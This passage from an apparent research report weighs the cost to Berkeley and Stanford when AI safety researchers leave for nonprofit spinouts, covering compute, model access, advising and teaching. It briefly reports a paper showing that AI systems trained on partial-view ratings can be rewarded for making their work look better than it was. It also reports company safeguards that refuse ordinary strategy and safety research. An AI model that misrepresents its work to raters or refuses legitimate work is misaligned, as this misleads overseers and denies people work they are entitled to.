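Individual chances also varied widely around the average. Gleave and Hendrycks had both led research and would presumably have been serious candidates. Gates had moved towards community work. Berkeley requires applicants for its assistant professorships to have a doctorate or be enrolled in a doctoral program, so Filan and Chan would have had to stay in their programs or finish. But a spinout could be the reason someone leaves early, so it would be wrong to put either of their chances at zero. If Gleave and Hendrycks each had a 50%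 chance and the other three had 10% each, the expected number of professors among the five would be 1.3, an average p of 0.26.

The value of r depends on whether the department fills the post and whether the person it hires works on safety. Departments filled 78% of assistant professorships in 2025. At that rate, 64% of the people hired instead would have to be safety researchers for r to be 0.5, but only 13% for r to be 0.1. Because departments search across all of computer science, 13% seems much closer to the truth. A department that specifically wanted a safety researcher would be more likely to find another, but the advertisements suggest that few departments search for one.

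Replacing one safety professor with another can also leave a different school short of one. About a third of new assistant professors in the Taulbee figures came from another school. If Berkeley fills a post by hiring a safety researcher from Michigan, Michigan then has to find a new adviser.

Most of the five graduates probably wouldn't have become professors, which supports the view that the loss is small. But if one had, the person hired in their place would probably have worked on something other than safety, which weakens that view. If each graduate had about a 0.3 chance of becoming a professor (p) and each replacement had about a 0.1 chance of working on safety (r), the expected loss is a little over one safety professorship. If a quarter of the lost posts would have been at Berkeley or Stanford, the same share as for CHAI's four professors, the two universities' combined expected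 loss is about a third of one professor.

Some of that loss could be temporary. EECS said in its 2025 advertisement that it was interested in people who had "achieved excellence in careers outside academia", and a few years of good research at a spinout might help an application. But only 13% of the computing faculty and postdocs hired in 2025 came from industry, and most of them took jobs outside the tenure track.

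Better data on p would improve the estimate most, because changing p from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies the loss by six, whereas changing r from 0.5 to 0.1 less than doubles it. The simplest way to get that data would be to ask graduates at spinouts whether they applied for professorships, how many interviews and offers they had, and what they would have done if they hadn't joined. They might answer the last question in a way that flatters themselves or their employer, but there are records of applications and offers. Estimating r would require knowing who was hired when a safety candidate withdrew or declined an offer. Departments keep their shortlists confidential, though they could report candidates' research areas without naming anyone.

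N is also incomplete, since it leaves out Steinhardt's and Liang's former students, and it will rise as the spinouts grow. If ten of the people Transluce plans to hire within a year were new Berkeley or Stanford graduates with the same p of 0.3 and r of 0.1, the expected loss would rise by another 2.7 professorships. Ten may be too many, though, because many of Transluce's recruits come from outside universities.

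## Whether safety research can be done on university compute

Gleave and others have argued that universities cannot support some of the research the spinouts do. If so, fewer of the people at spinouts would otherwise have become professors, and the estimate of the loss based on CHAI's records is too high. For most kinds of safety research, though, a group at Berkeley or Stanford can probably get enough chips. Engineers and access to companies' unreleased models are harder to get.

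### Chips at Stanford and Berkeley

Stanford's shared AI cluster, Marlowe, has 248 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), according to Stanford HAI's *About Marlowe*. Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates* reports that the cluster delivered just over 3 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) between October 2024 and the end of August 2026. It could have delivered about 4 million running nonstop, so it was busy roughly three-quarters of the time.

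More than 200 research groups have used Marlowe. An equal split would have given each about 15,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than one GPU running continuously for the whole 22 months.

In practice the shares are very unequal, because Stanford lets some groups reserve most of the machine. Dan Yamins's group had 192 chips for a run that was scheduled to start in late May 2026 and finished by July 1. The group trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict how the physical world responds to actions, according to Stanford HAI's *From the lab*. In September, Jure Leskovec's group reserved up to 192 chips for a week to train a model of living cells. When one group uses 192 chips, everyone else shares the remaining 56. Neither project was about AI safety, but a Stanford safety group could presumably apply for a similar reservation.

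Berkeley's figures are older and less complete. Data Center Dynamics' *UC Berkeley signs supercomputer hosting agreement with NASA Ames Research Center* reports 32 GPUs in a new part of Savio, the university's shared cluster. The article dates from 2024 or earlier and leaves out the rest of Savio and any chips that research groups own, so a Berkeley group can probably use more today. The University of California is considering building its own AI data centers, but it had made no formal proposal by late November 2026, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. The discussion there is mostly about replacing commercial chatbots, which would not necessarily help researchers who want to train a model or study its internals.

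### National clusters, donated time and credits

Researchers at both universities can also apply to use machines elsewhere. Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech runs with the University of Illinois, has 464 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs and is open to researchers nationwide. The National Research Platform pools 1,465 GPUs for many campuses. Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses* reports that about 800 of them were in use on an average day in 2025, which left more than 600 free.

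The table includes Harvard's cluster for comparison, using the figure in the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*.

| Cluster | Who can use it | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | Stanford research groups | 248 |
| Savio, new part only | Berkeley research groups | 32 (2024 or earlier) |
| Nexus | Researchers nationwide | 464 |
| National Research Platform | Researchers at participating campuses | 1,465 |
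| Kempner AI Cluster | The Kempner Institute's research community at Harvard | 1,144 |

These totals mix chips of different ages and strengths, so they are only a rough guide. Still, one Harvard institute's cluster has more than four times as many GPUs as Stanford's Marlowe. A campus's compute depends partly on what the university and its donors choose to buy.

The federal government's main program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing time. According to UC Riverside Research Computing's guide *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, projects can include training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and NAIRR also offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Companies provide some of the computing time. The cloud provider Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, according to the National Science Foundation.

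NAIRR is small for a national program. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Split evenly among them, Voltage Park's gift would come to about 1,100 hours each. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the program (Bruch, 2026), but that money is for operations and may not buy many chips.

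Most academics have much less computing power than these clusters suggest. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford probably have more. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities, a group that includes both, used about three-quarters of the computing time on the NSF's shared national systems.

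### Eight chips for a week

Suppose a doctoral student studies the internals of a language model that anyone can download, and the experiments run on eight GPUs for a full week (168 hours). The study takes 8 × 168 = 1,344 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary by provider and by month, but it would cost $4,032 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, or $13,440 at $10.

A Stanford student might pay nothing, because Stanford Data Science offers 5,000 free GPU-hours to groups new to the Marlowe cluster (*Free Introductory GPU Hours to Unlock Marlowe's Potential for Breakthrough Research*). That is more than enough for three such studies. A typical academic, who has four GPUs, could do one such study in two weeks if the model fits in the GPUs' memory.

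A finished paper usually takes more than one good week, though, since experiments fail and reviewers ask for more. Twenty weeks on eight chips would take 26,880 GPU-hours, well above an equal share of Marlowe, and cost about $81,000 at the same rate. That is a serious expense for one student's project, but an ordinary research grant can cover it.

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips. Running 100,000 chips for 90 days would use 216 million GPU-hours, about 160,000 times as many as the student. At $3 an hour, that would cost $648 million, which fits the usual estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars. Marlowe would need 99 years to do the same computing. This comparison probably understates the gap, because the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer.

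A spinout's computing power is much closer to the student's than to the company's. With $1 million a year for compute, it could rent 38 GPUs all year at $3 an hour each. To match Marlowe, it would need about $6.5 million a year. A nonprofit with that much money would have an advantage over one Stanford group because it wouldn't have to share the GPUs with 200 others. The Center for AI Safety has had enough chips to lend some to academics. But no spinout in the table of founders could train a frontier model on a budget like this.

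### Which safety research fits on a campus

How much of a problem the shortage is depends on the kind of research.

| Kind of research | What it mainly needs | Feasible on campus? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Time and mathematical skill | Yes |
| Evaluating released models | Credits for a company's public interface | Yes, unless safeguards block the test |
| Interpretability of open-weight models | From one GPU to a few dozen | Yes |
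| Training mid-sized models with deliberate flaws | Dozens or hundreds of GPUs, and engineers | Sometimes |
| Training frontier models | 100,000 GPUs or more | No |
| Studying unreleased models | A company's permission | Rarely |

Theoretical safety research needs almost no compute. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper mostly from Berkeley by Leon Lang, Russell, Dragan and others, proves that when people rate an AI system after seeing only part of what it did, training on those ratings can reward the system for making its work look better than it was.

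Evaluations need more money but few chips, since the company that owns the model runs it. In 2024, Percy Liang and other Stanford researchers released Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. They used it to test eight models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, requires access to a model's parameters, so researchers outside the companies mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *AxBench*, a 2025 paper by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, compared methods for finding and steering concepts inside two of Google's Gemma models. Instructing the models in words steered them better than any method that changed their internal workings. The larger model's 9 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit in the 80 gigabytes of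 memory on a single Marlowe chip.

Bigger open-weight models are harder to study. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least thirteen such chips just to hold it. Someone with four GPUs could not load it, but it would fit on two of Marlowe's 31 eight-chip machines.

Company safeguards have lately become a different obstacle to evaluating released models. They make models refuse dangerous requests, but can also block legitimate research. In replies to *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, one person called cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for their team's safety experiments. Another, from the nonprofit Forethought, said Anthropic's Fable often refused ordinary strategy research. Both seem to have worked outside universities, so moving to a nonprofit had not solved the problem for them.

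The post lists FAR.AI, the Alignment Research Center and most MATS projects alongside academic labs as "outsiders", who may have to work with weaker models than frontier lab staff use. It predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. On this view, most spinouts would face the same limit on model access as Berkeley and Stanford.

### Access to unreleased models

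On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, none of them a university, as "embedded assessors" whose staff examine the company's safety work from within. This role gives them more access to the company than most outsiders have. Two of the four, METR and Transluce, are in the table of spinouts, and the others are Apollo Research and Goodfire.

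Depending on the project, OpenAI may give assessors source code, training data, talks with its researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, according to an OpenAI description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. University researchers with only public tools could not do this work, however many chips they had.

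Transluce's agreement is narrower. Its staff get access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. At least one is for internal use only, and staff can read the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute. OpenAI also approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce may not publish results about the internal-only models.

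Critics think the four assessors got too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, one of the four, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

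Spinouts had some special access before this program. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. In exchange, METR had to agree to confidentiality, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

No university group appears to have terms like those of the embedded assessors. Academics got much less on the same day, when OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced free access to ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers worldwide. That access is useful for doing research with AI, but it doesn't let anyone examine an unreleased model. Academics are not shut out altogether, since in December 2024 OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test upcoming models. Even before these programs, Bucknall and Trager (2023),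 in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, were concerned that closed models could leave outside researchers without enough access for important safety work.

A likely reason the assessors were let in is that they can assign experienced staff to a project full time and accept a company's conditions. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which a professor could hardly do with five or six doctoral students who have classes to take and theses to write. Nonprofit status is probably not the reason, because Goodfire is a for-profit company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion.

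The conditions would also suit a university badly. Doctoral students need results they can publish, and universities often refuse contracts that let a sponsor hold results back. Steinhardt leads both a Berkeley group and a spinout with this access, Transluce, but his Berkeley students would presumably see OpenAI's internal models only if they joined Transluce's embedded team and OpenAI approved them. This gives him a good reason, unrelated to Berkeley's compute, to do this kind of research through Transluce.

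### Engineers and approvals

Chips are of little use without people who can run large experiments on them. Marlowe lists a director, a program manager and four scientists who help faculty adapt their code and spread training over many machines. There is one scientist for every fifty groups that have used the cluster. The scientists have backgrounds in fields such as statistics, biomedicine and cosmology, so they could help a safety group with a slow training run but probably not with the design of an evaluation.

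A spinout can keep several engineers on one project for years, which costs far more than the computing for a small study. The lowest salary in CHAI's advertisement for a research scientist, $124,200, would pay for about thirty of the one-week experiments at $3 per GPU-hour. University pay scales, one-year contracts and staff hiring freezes make good engineers harder to recruit, especially when frontier labs want them too. A large enough gift to a Berkeley group could pay for engineers, but the group would still have to hire them under the university's rules.

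Universities can also be slow to let researchers use the AI resources they have been awarded. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programs that offer academics AI credits, subscriptions or computing time, including Stanford HAI's grants of Google Cloud credits. Nearly all made clear who could apply, but six did not specify how long access would last, and eight or nine left it unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further approval from the university.

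Lavinda also followed one award on which she was the principal investigator, at an unnamed American university. She had received a workspace for 25 people and asked the university whether her students could use it with public data. University policy required a review even for free AI products. Eighteen days later she had a ticket number but still no decision. One short case can't show how common such delays are, and Berkeley or Stanford may well handle these requests better. A nonprofit with twenty employees may decide faster, because the person who wants the tool can speak directly to the person who approves it.

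The spinouts avoid part of the compute limit, mainly because they don't have to share compute. They gain more from being able to hire engineers, sign agreements quickly and send people to work inside a company. A university could get some of these advantages without a bigger cluster by employing permanent research engineers and setting a deadline for approvals.

### The case for slow and unfashionable questions

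Some academics would reply that competing on compute is a mistake. Allen and Taufer note that scarcity has often led academics to inventive ideas that others later scaled up. A student with five years and a patient adviser can also work on a question that no company needs answered soon, which is a good argument for keeping safety research at universities.

The evidence that compute improves research is mixed. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers on large general-purpose models tended to get more citations when they used more compute. They found no strong link between compute and whether the research was done in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading conferences on language processing and reached the conclusion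 in its title. Because both studies looked at existing papers, they provide little evidence about experiments that researchers never attempted because they lacked the chips.

The need for grants also limits professors' freedom to choose slow questions. The NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer worry that faculty will choose fundable work over the work they think matters most. A spinout has to please donors, but one who cares about an obscure problem may be enough.

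The need for compute explains very little about why the Alignment Research Center was set up outside a university. Much of its work is theoretical and could be done in a mathematics department without buying any GPUs. Its founder, Paul Christiano, gave up access to far more compute than most professors ever have when he left OpenAI.

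## What departures do to teaching and to later students

The compounding view depends on what happens to students after a professor leaves. The most detailed study of this in AI, by the finance researchers Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, covers startup founding rather than research careers. They found that universities whose AI professors left for business later produced fewer graduates who founded AI startups. They did not look at moves to nonprofits, so their results apply more directly to the frontier labs than to the spinouts.

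### The study of 211 departures

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn profiles to identify 4,086 AI professors and searched for those who had moved into business. They found 211 tenured or tenure-track professors at North American universities who did so between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded startups. A third of the 211 kept a university post.

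One of the professors left in 2004, and 40 left in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 over the whole period, more than any other company. Berkeley lost 11 and Stanford lost 8, the third and fifth most among all the universities. The true totals are probably higher, because the profiles covered only about 70% of AI professors at the four universities Gofman and Jin checked. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), which uses the same researchers' data, reports 33 departures in 2019, so departures stopped rising for at least a year.

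Gofman and Jin then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI startups. For each graduating class, they calculated what share of the university's AI professors had left per year, on average, in the years before. Their main equation was:

ln(1 + founders) = university effect + year effect + β × departure rate + φ × department ranking

The university effect removes lasting differences, such as Stanford's closeness to Silicon Valley. The year effect removes changes that affected every university at once. β then measures whether a university produced fewer founders than it usually does after losing more professors than it usually does.

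It did, but only after some kinds of departure. The table shows where the fall was statistically clear.

| | Clear fall in AI founders | No clear fall |
|---|---|---|
| When the professor left | Four to six years before graduation | One to three years before |
| Professor's rank | Tenured | Untenured |
| Professor's field | Deep learning | Other kinds of AI |
| Department | Top ten in computer science | All others |
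| Graduate's highest degree | Master's or doctorate | Bachelor's |

A typical increase in tenured departures four to six years before graduation (one standard deviation, or 1.2 percentage points) was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in one plus the number of AI founders. At an average university, which produced 0.67 AI founders a year, that is only one fewer founder every thirteen years.

The numbers are much bigger at a top-ten department. Suppose one has 30 AI professors, and eight people from each graduating class found AI startups. If a tenured professor leaves, the average departure rate over six years rises by 1/(30 × 6), or 0.56 percentage points. By Gofman and Jin's estimate for top-ten departments, each class then produces about half a founder fewer, or about three fewer over six classes. Losing 3% of the university's AI professors therefore reduces its number of AI founders by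 almost 7%.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that the estimate is too high. Another is that the professors who left were unusually prominent. At universities that lost someone in 2018, the departing professors accounted for an average of 19% of citations to the university's AI professors, up from around 5% between 2005 and 2011.

Graduates who founded AI startups also raised less money if tenured professors had left four to six years before they graduated. The same typical increase in departures was associated with a 20% drop in early funding, or $1.66 million for the average startup. This result is based on only 238 founder-startup pairs.

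Gofman and Jin did not estimate separate effects for professors who founded startups and those who joined companies. Separate estimates would have been useful here, since a professor who founds a company or a nonprofit has an organization to run, whereas a hired researcher may have more time for students.

### Did the departures cause the fall?

Researchers can't randomly assign professors to leave, so Gofman and Jin tried to rule out other explanations one at a time. For instance, a university in general decline should also have produced fewer founders of other technology companies. They looked at 1,531 founders of software and IT companies outside AI and found no statistically significant fall.

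A general decline could still explain part of the result. For tenured professors who left four to six years before graduation, the estimate of β was −3.9 for AI founders and −3.0 for the others. The second estimate fell short of significance largely because its margin of error was more than twice as wide. The funding figures show a much clearer contrast, with an estimate close to zero for startups outside AI.

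A local slump is a less likely explanation, because 87% of the AI founders started their companies in a different city from their university. It also doesn't look as if the departing professors hired the best students, who then had no need to start companies. If they had, departures shortly before graduation should have had the largest effect, but they had the smallest. Universities whose former professors had raised more startup money, and could presumably hire more people, also did not produce significantly fewer founders.

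Gofman and Jin found no sign that universities attracted fewer good students after losing professors. The evidence is thin, because their sample was 424 doctoral students in AI who won prestigious fellowships early in their studies, or roughly one per university every two years. But the finding fits Naomi Saphra's comment that academia is not short of students, and it suggests that the loss comes after students arrive.

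The remaining explanation, which Gofman and Jin prefer, is that students learned less about AI. The result for deep learning supports this. Deep learning was new and few people could teach it, so a department that lost its expert could not easily find someone else to teach it. AI safety is in a similar position today, which is the best reason to think the study has some bearing on it.

The timing is harder to interpret for doctoral students. Gofman and Jin describe departures four to six years before graduation as happening before students enrolled. That is true for master's students, whose degrees take a year or two. But a doctoral student who takes five years enrolls in the middle of that period, so some of the professors would have left during the student's first year. For these students, the finding may reflect the loss of a possible adviser just when they were choosing one.

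Even if the departures caused the fall, a university that produces fewer startup founders may still produce as many researchers. Some would-be founders may even have stayed in academia. Some people who worry about the risks of AI would not regard fewer AI startups as a loss.

### Part-time departures and replacements

An earlier version of the study included a result that matters for Berkeley. Gofman (2021) wrote in *The AI brain drain*, on the University of Rochester business school's blog, that students did worse when a professor kept a university post while working in industry than when the professor left completely. He suggested that such professors are distracted from teaching and that the university can't hire a full-time replacement. He also pointed out that the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep a post, so their students had more to lose in the first place.

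The effect on startups also depended heavily on who replaced the departed professor. Gofman saw no measurable effect when the replacement was of similar standing, but greater harm when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university.

Neither result is in the 2022 manuscript. The earlier sample was also smaller, at 363 founders, and the classification of professors changed between versions. The first version counted close to 90 who had founded startups, and the second counted 62. A sample that size could show "no measurable effect" even if there were a moderate one. The published version appeared in the Journal of Finance in 2024 and gives the same explanation of why students founded fewer startups.

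I doubt that Jacob Steinhardt's part-time arrangement is worse for Berkeley's students than a resignation would be, though it could be if Gofman was right about part-time work. A resignation helps students only if the department hires someone who can supervise the same subject, and judging by its advertisements, Berkeley is far from certain to hire another safety researcher. A student who wants to study the oversight of language models is probably better off with half of Steinhardt's time than with all of a database expert's. The argument against a long full-time leave is much stronger, because students then have neither the professor nor a replacement.

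Universities differ in how much they let professors also work for companies. Stefano Ermon, an associate professor at Stanford, said the university dislikes sharing professors with companies and that "they want people to be 100% committed to academia", according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. A Stanford professor with a serious company offer may therefore be under more pressure to choose one job or the other than a professor at Berkeley. Sanmi Koyejo's case will test this, since his status at Stanford is still unclear.

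### Students who want to become researchers

Better evidence on research careers comes from mathematics in the 1930s. The Nazi government expelled many of Germany's mathematics professors, and some departments lost far more than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their doctoral students. Comparing students across these departments is therefore close to running an experiment on how losing professors affects students.

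*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsions to estimate how much the quality of a department's professors affected its doctoral students. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. According to Times Higher Education, the dismissals hurt students of highly cited professors most, and the harm did not come merely from having more students per professor. So hiring enough people to keep class sizes down would not have been enough.

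*Peer Effects in Science*, a related study of the dismissals, found that the quality of the local faculty did not affect other professors' productivity, which depended more on their co-authors, who could be anywhere. If the same is true at Berkeley, Anca Dragan's absence hurts her students a great deal but has very little effect on Stuart Russell's own research.

The 10-point effect is probably too large to apply directly to one professor's departure today. The expulsions quickly removed many leading mathematicians, and a student in Germany in 1934 had few other sources of help. A Berkeley student can write to people at other universities, watch their talks and read their papers as soon as they post them. Waldinger's result is still good evidence that advisers can affect careers.

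Modern evidence also leaves more doubt about how much advisers contribute. Angrist and Diederichs (2024) studied economics doctorates at eight highly selective American universities and found that students whose advisers published a lot tended to publish more themselves. But the evidence that the advisers caused this was much weaker when they compared whole schools, so part of the pattern may come from famous advisers attracting ambitious students who might do well under someone else.

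Angrist and Diederichs also found that a minority of professors did most of the advising, so the average effect of losing a professor can be misleading. The effect on doctoral students can range from none, if the professor supervises nobody, to a large gap in advising, if the professor supervises many.

Replacing a senior professor with a junior one may do less harm than Gofman's results suggest. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that doctoral students of early-career advisers published more and were cited more than students of mid-career or late-career advisers. They also had more co-authors, and students with more co-authors were more likely to get an American faculty job. Students of late-career advisers, however, kept more of their advisers' contacts after graduating, especially senior contacts.

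These are associations, and early-career advisers who need results for tenure may well select or push their students differently. But research careers bear more directly on the supply of safety professors than startups do. If Berkeley hired a new assistant professor who worked on alignment, students would not necessarily be worse off than they were under a more famous adviser.

Departures can hurt later students even when their own professors stay, because students learn partly from papers written elsewhere. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found that those who moved to top technology firms then published less. They put the total loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science. These losses come from moves to large companies, and a move to a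 nonprofit that publishes its work should deprive students of far fewer papers.

The same paper has a somewhat encouraging result for universities. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, but it also made female students and postdocs more likely to get tenure-track posts.

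### Safety courses at Berkeley and Stanford

A professor's departure disrupts teaching less than it disrupts supervision, because a department can often find someone else to give a lecture course. Stanford's main introduction to AI safety did not depend on a professor.

Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow in Clark Barrett's research group, created and teaches CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, according to Stanford. In fall 2025 he gave six of the first eight lectures, on topics such as reward functions and how to encode human preferences in AI. Guests gave the other two, and one of them, Sydney Katz of Stanford, spoke about checking that AI systems work as intended (Stanford, 2025). The course also covers interpretability, robustness and evaluations, which are close to what the spinouts do. Stanford describes the course's focus as current technical solutions and their limitations.

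Relying on a postdoc is also risky, because postdoctoral contracts are temporary and someone with Lamparth's background could easily get an offer from a spinout, a frontier lab or another university. If he left and nobody took over, Stanford could lose its introductory course without losing a professor. But a new instructor could reuse his syllabus, slides and reading list, which makes the course easier to hand over than a half-finished thesis.

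*MS&E 318* (Udell, 2026) describes a more advanced course, a seminar called Constrained and Safe AI that a Stanford professor taught from January to March 2026. Students led discussions of recent papers and wrote a research project that made up most of the grade. The topics included ways to align large language models, and students needed a background in mathematical optimization.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative also lists an Introduction to AI Safety as STS 10, under science, technology and society. It has the same title as CS 120 and may be the same course under another department's code, so it may not be a third course. Two Stanford professors, Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, teach the initiative's broader class on preventing catastrophes, which covers AI along with other dangers. None of the Stanford professors who went to Meta or Anthropic taught either of the technical courses,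 so their leaves did not directly deprive those courses of a teacher.

Berkeley offered a course, Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety, that combined safety with a general introduction to language models. A co-teacher announced in a forum post, *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML safety*, that the lecture videos were online. The co-teacher was probably Dan Hendrycks, since the post also refers readers to the website of his AI safety textbook. If so, the founder of a spinout was helping to teach at the university he had left. Anyone can still watch the recordings, including students at universities with no safety researchers.

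Student demand is unlikely to be a problem, judging by a Stanford course on AI in general rather than safety. CS 153, Frontier Systems, had room for 500 students in spring 2026 and still had a waitlist, according to The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026). Its two lead instructors had arranged for guests such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, so people from industry can help a university teach undergraduates on a large scale.

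Doctoral training needs far more faculty per student than lecture courses do. Two instructors could run a course for 500 undergraduates, but 500 doctoral students would need about 100 advisers if each adviser took five. A spinout researcher who gives a guest lecture at Stanford is helping with lecturing, which was already the easiest part of the university's work to staff.

### Who supervises students when an adviser leaves

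A doctoral student whose adviser moves to another university can often move too. One student, writing on a blog from the publisher PLOS, was in their fourth year when their adviser announced that the laboratory was moving. Many of their labmates moved to the new city, but the student stayed and finished with a second adviser, whom their program had required them to have. As far as the student could tell, nobody tracks how often this happens or how it affects people's careers.

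When an adviser leaves for a company or a nonprofit, students usually cannot follow and still finish their doctorates, because the new employer does not award them. But Meta sometimes lets students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work at its research lab FAIR while they pursue a doctorate at a local university, and according to Parekh's newsletter, some of the researchers who wrote Meta's first Llama paper trained this way. A safety nonprofit could in principle set up something similar with Berkeley, but the student would still need a professor to take formal responsibility for the thesis.

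A second adviser is the simplest protection against an adviser's departure, and having one seems to be common at CHAI. Eight of its former doctoral students have entries that name their advisers, and five name at least two. Lawrence Chan was advised by both Dragan and Russell, so he still had an adviser on campus when Dragan joined Google DeepMind, though by then Chan had been working at METR for almost a year.

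Students can also finish a doctorate with an adviser who has left the university. Tom Griffiths, who advised Vael Gates at Berkeley, moved to Princeton in 2018, about two years after Gates began. Gates earned a Berkeley doctorate in 2021, five years after starting. One success doesn't show that such arrangements usually work. Griffiths also remained an academic and had strong reasons to help a student publish, whereas an adviser at a frontier lab may be unable to discuss much of their current work.

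Relying on a second adviser puts more work on whoever stays. At CHAI, this is often Russell. The directory lists him as the adviser of more than half of its doctoral students and the mentor of five postdocs. He received his doctorate in 1986, so he may retire before he leaves Berkeley for an outside employer. The group would then lose its main adviser for a reason unrelated to the spinouts, and Dragan's absence would matter more than it does now.

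Current students therefore have some protection, which makes new admissions the bigger concern. A professor on leave can keep meeting four or five current students by video every week and still decide not to take anyone new. That would be reasonable, because advising a first-year student is a commitment of about five years and a leave lasts two.

It is too soon to know how many students each safety adviser will take for the fall of 2027, because applicants are writing to professors now and departments will make their offers early next year. Professors' notices about taking new students are a useful early sign, but they go out of date quickly. Emma Pierson is the only member of CHAI's faculty whose directory entry has one, and it invites applications for the fall of 2025. The lists of first-year students on each group's website next autumn will be more reliable.

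### Four years without new students

Suppose a safety professor who normally graduates one doctoral student a year goes to work elsewhere and admits no students for four years. If the department doesn't replace those places, it eventually trains four fewer safety researchers. CHAI's alumni list shows where fifteen earlier doctoral students went, which gives a rough idea of what those four would have done.

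| Destination | Share of CHAI's list | Expected loss from four missing students |
|---|---|---|
| Professorship | 3 of 15 | 0.8 |
| Safety nonprofit | 5 of 15 | 1.3 |
| Frontier lab | 5 of 15 | 1.3 |
| Other company | 2 of 15 | 0.5 |

When the professor leaves, universities lose 0.8 of a future professor. Nonprofits lose more, 1.3 future employees, because they hire more of the professor's graduates than universities do. A nonprofit that hired the professor away would therefore reduce its own field's supply of recruits.

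The shares are based on very few people, and the more recent graduates on the list have made different career choices from the earlier ones. All three professors had finished by 2020. Of the six people with a finishing date of 2022 or later, four are at frontier labs and two at nonprofits. Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan, who have no finishing date, are also at nonprofits, and counting them makes the split four to four. At that ratio, the labs and the nonprofits would each lose two of the four missing students. The universities might still lose someone, since two recent graduates who are not on the list, Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad, took academic jobs.

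An individual spinout has little reason to take this loss into account. A spinout that usually hires one in five of the graduates who go to safety nonprofits would gain four years of an experienced researcher's work and lose about a quarter of one recruit, several years later. The other nonprofits, the universities and the frontier labs would bear the rest of the loss. Even founders who care about the whole field could easily decide that the professor is worth more to their spinout now.

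The field also loses the research that the four students would have done during their degrees. At five years each, that is 20 years of work, though a first-year student is much less productive than the professor.

These figures assume that none of the four applicants would have become safety researchers without a place at Berkeley, which is too pessimistic because strong applicants usually apply to several universities. If two of the four found a good safety adviser elsewhere without displacing anyone, the loss would fall by half, to 0.4 of a professor and about 0.7 of a nonprofit employee. Berkeley would still have trained four fewer students, so a university can lose more than the field does.

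A professor who works half-time at a spinout might still admit a student every other year. Over four years, that would mean two fewer doctorates rather than four fewer. Steinhardt may be in roughly this situation. But if he still admits as many students as he did before 2024, Berkeley has lost no places, and any loss would be in how much of his attention each student gets.

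## What the spinouts give back to the universities

Spinouts lend computing power to academics, pass on grants, host visitors, write papers with professors, and train people who may later apply for doctorates. Much of the money comes from foundations. Most of the help goes to professors who are still on campus, so it does little for a student whose adviser has left. All the organizations discussed here are nonprofits, so the evidence doesn't apply to frontier labs, which make their own gifts to universities.

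| What academics get | Size | Known share at Berkeley or Stanford | Main source of the money |
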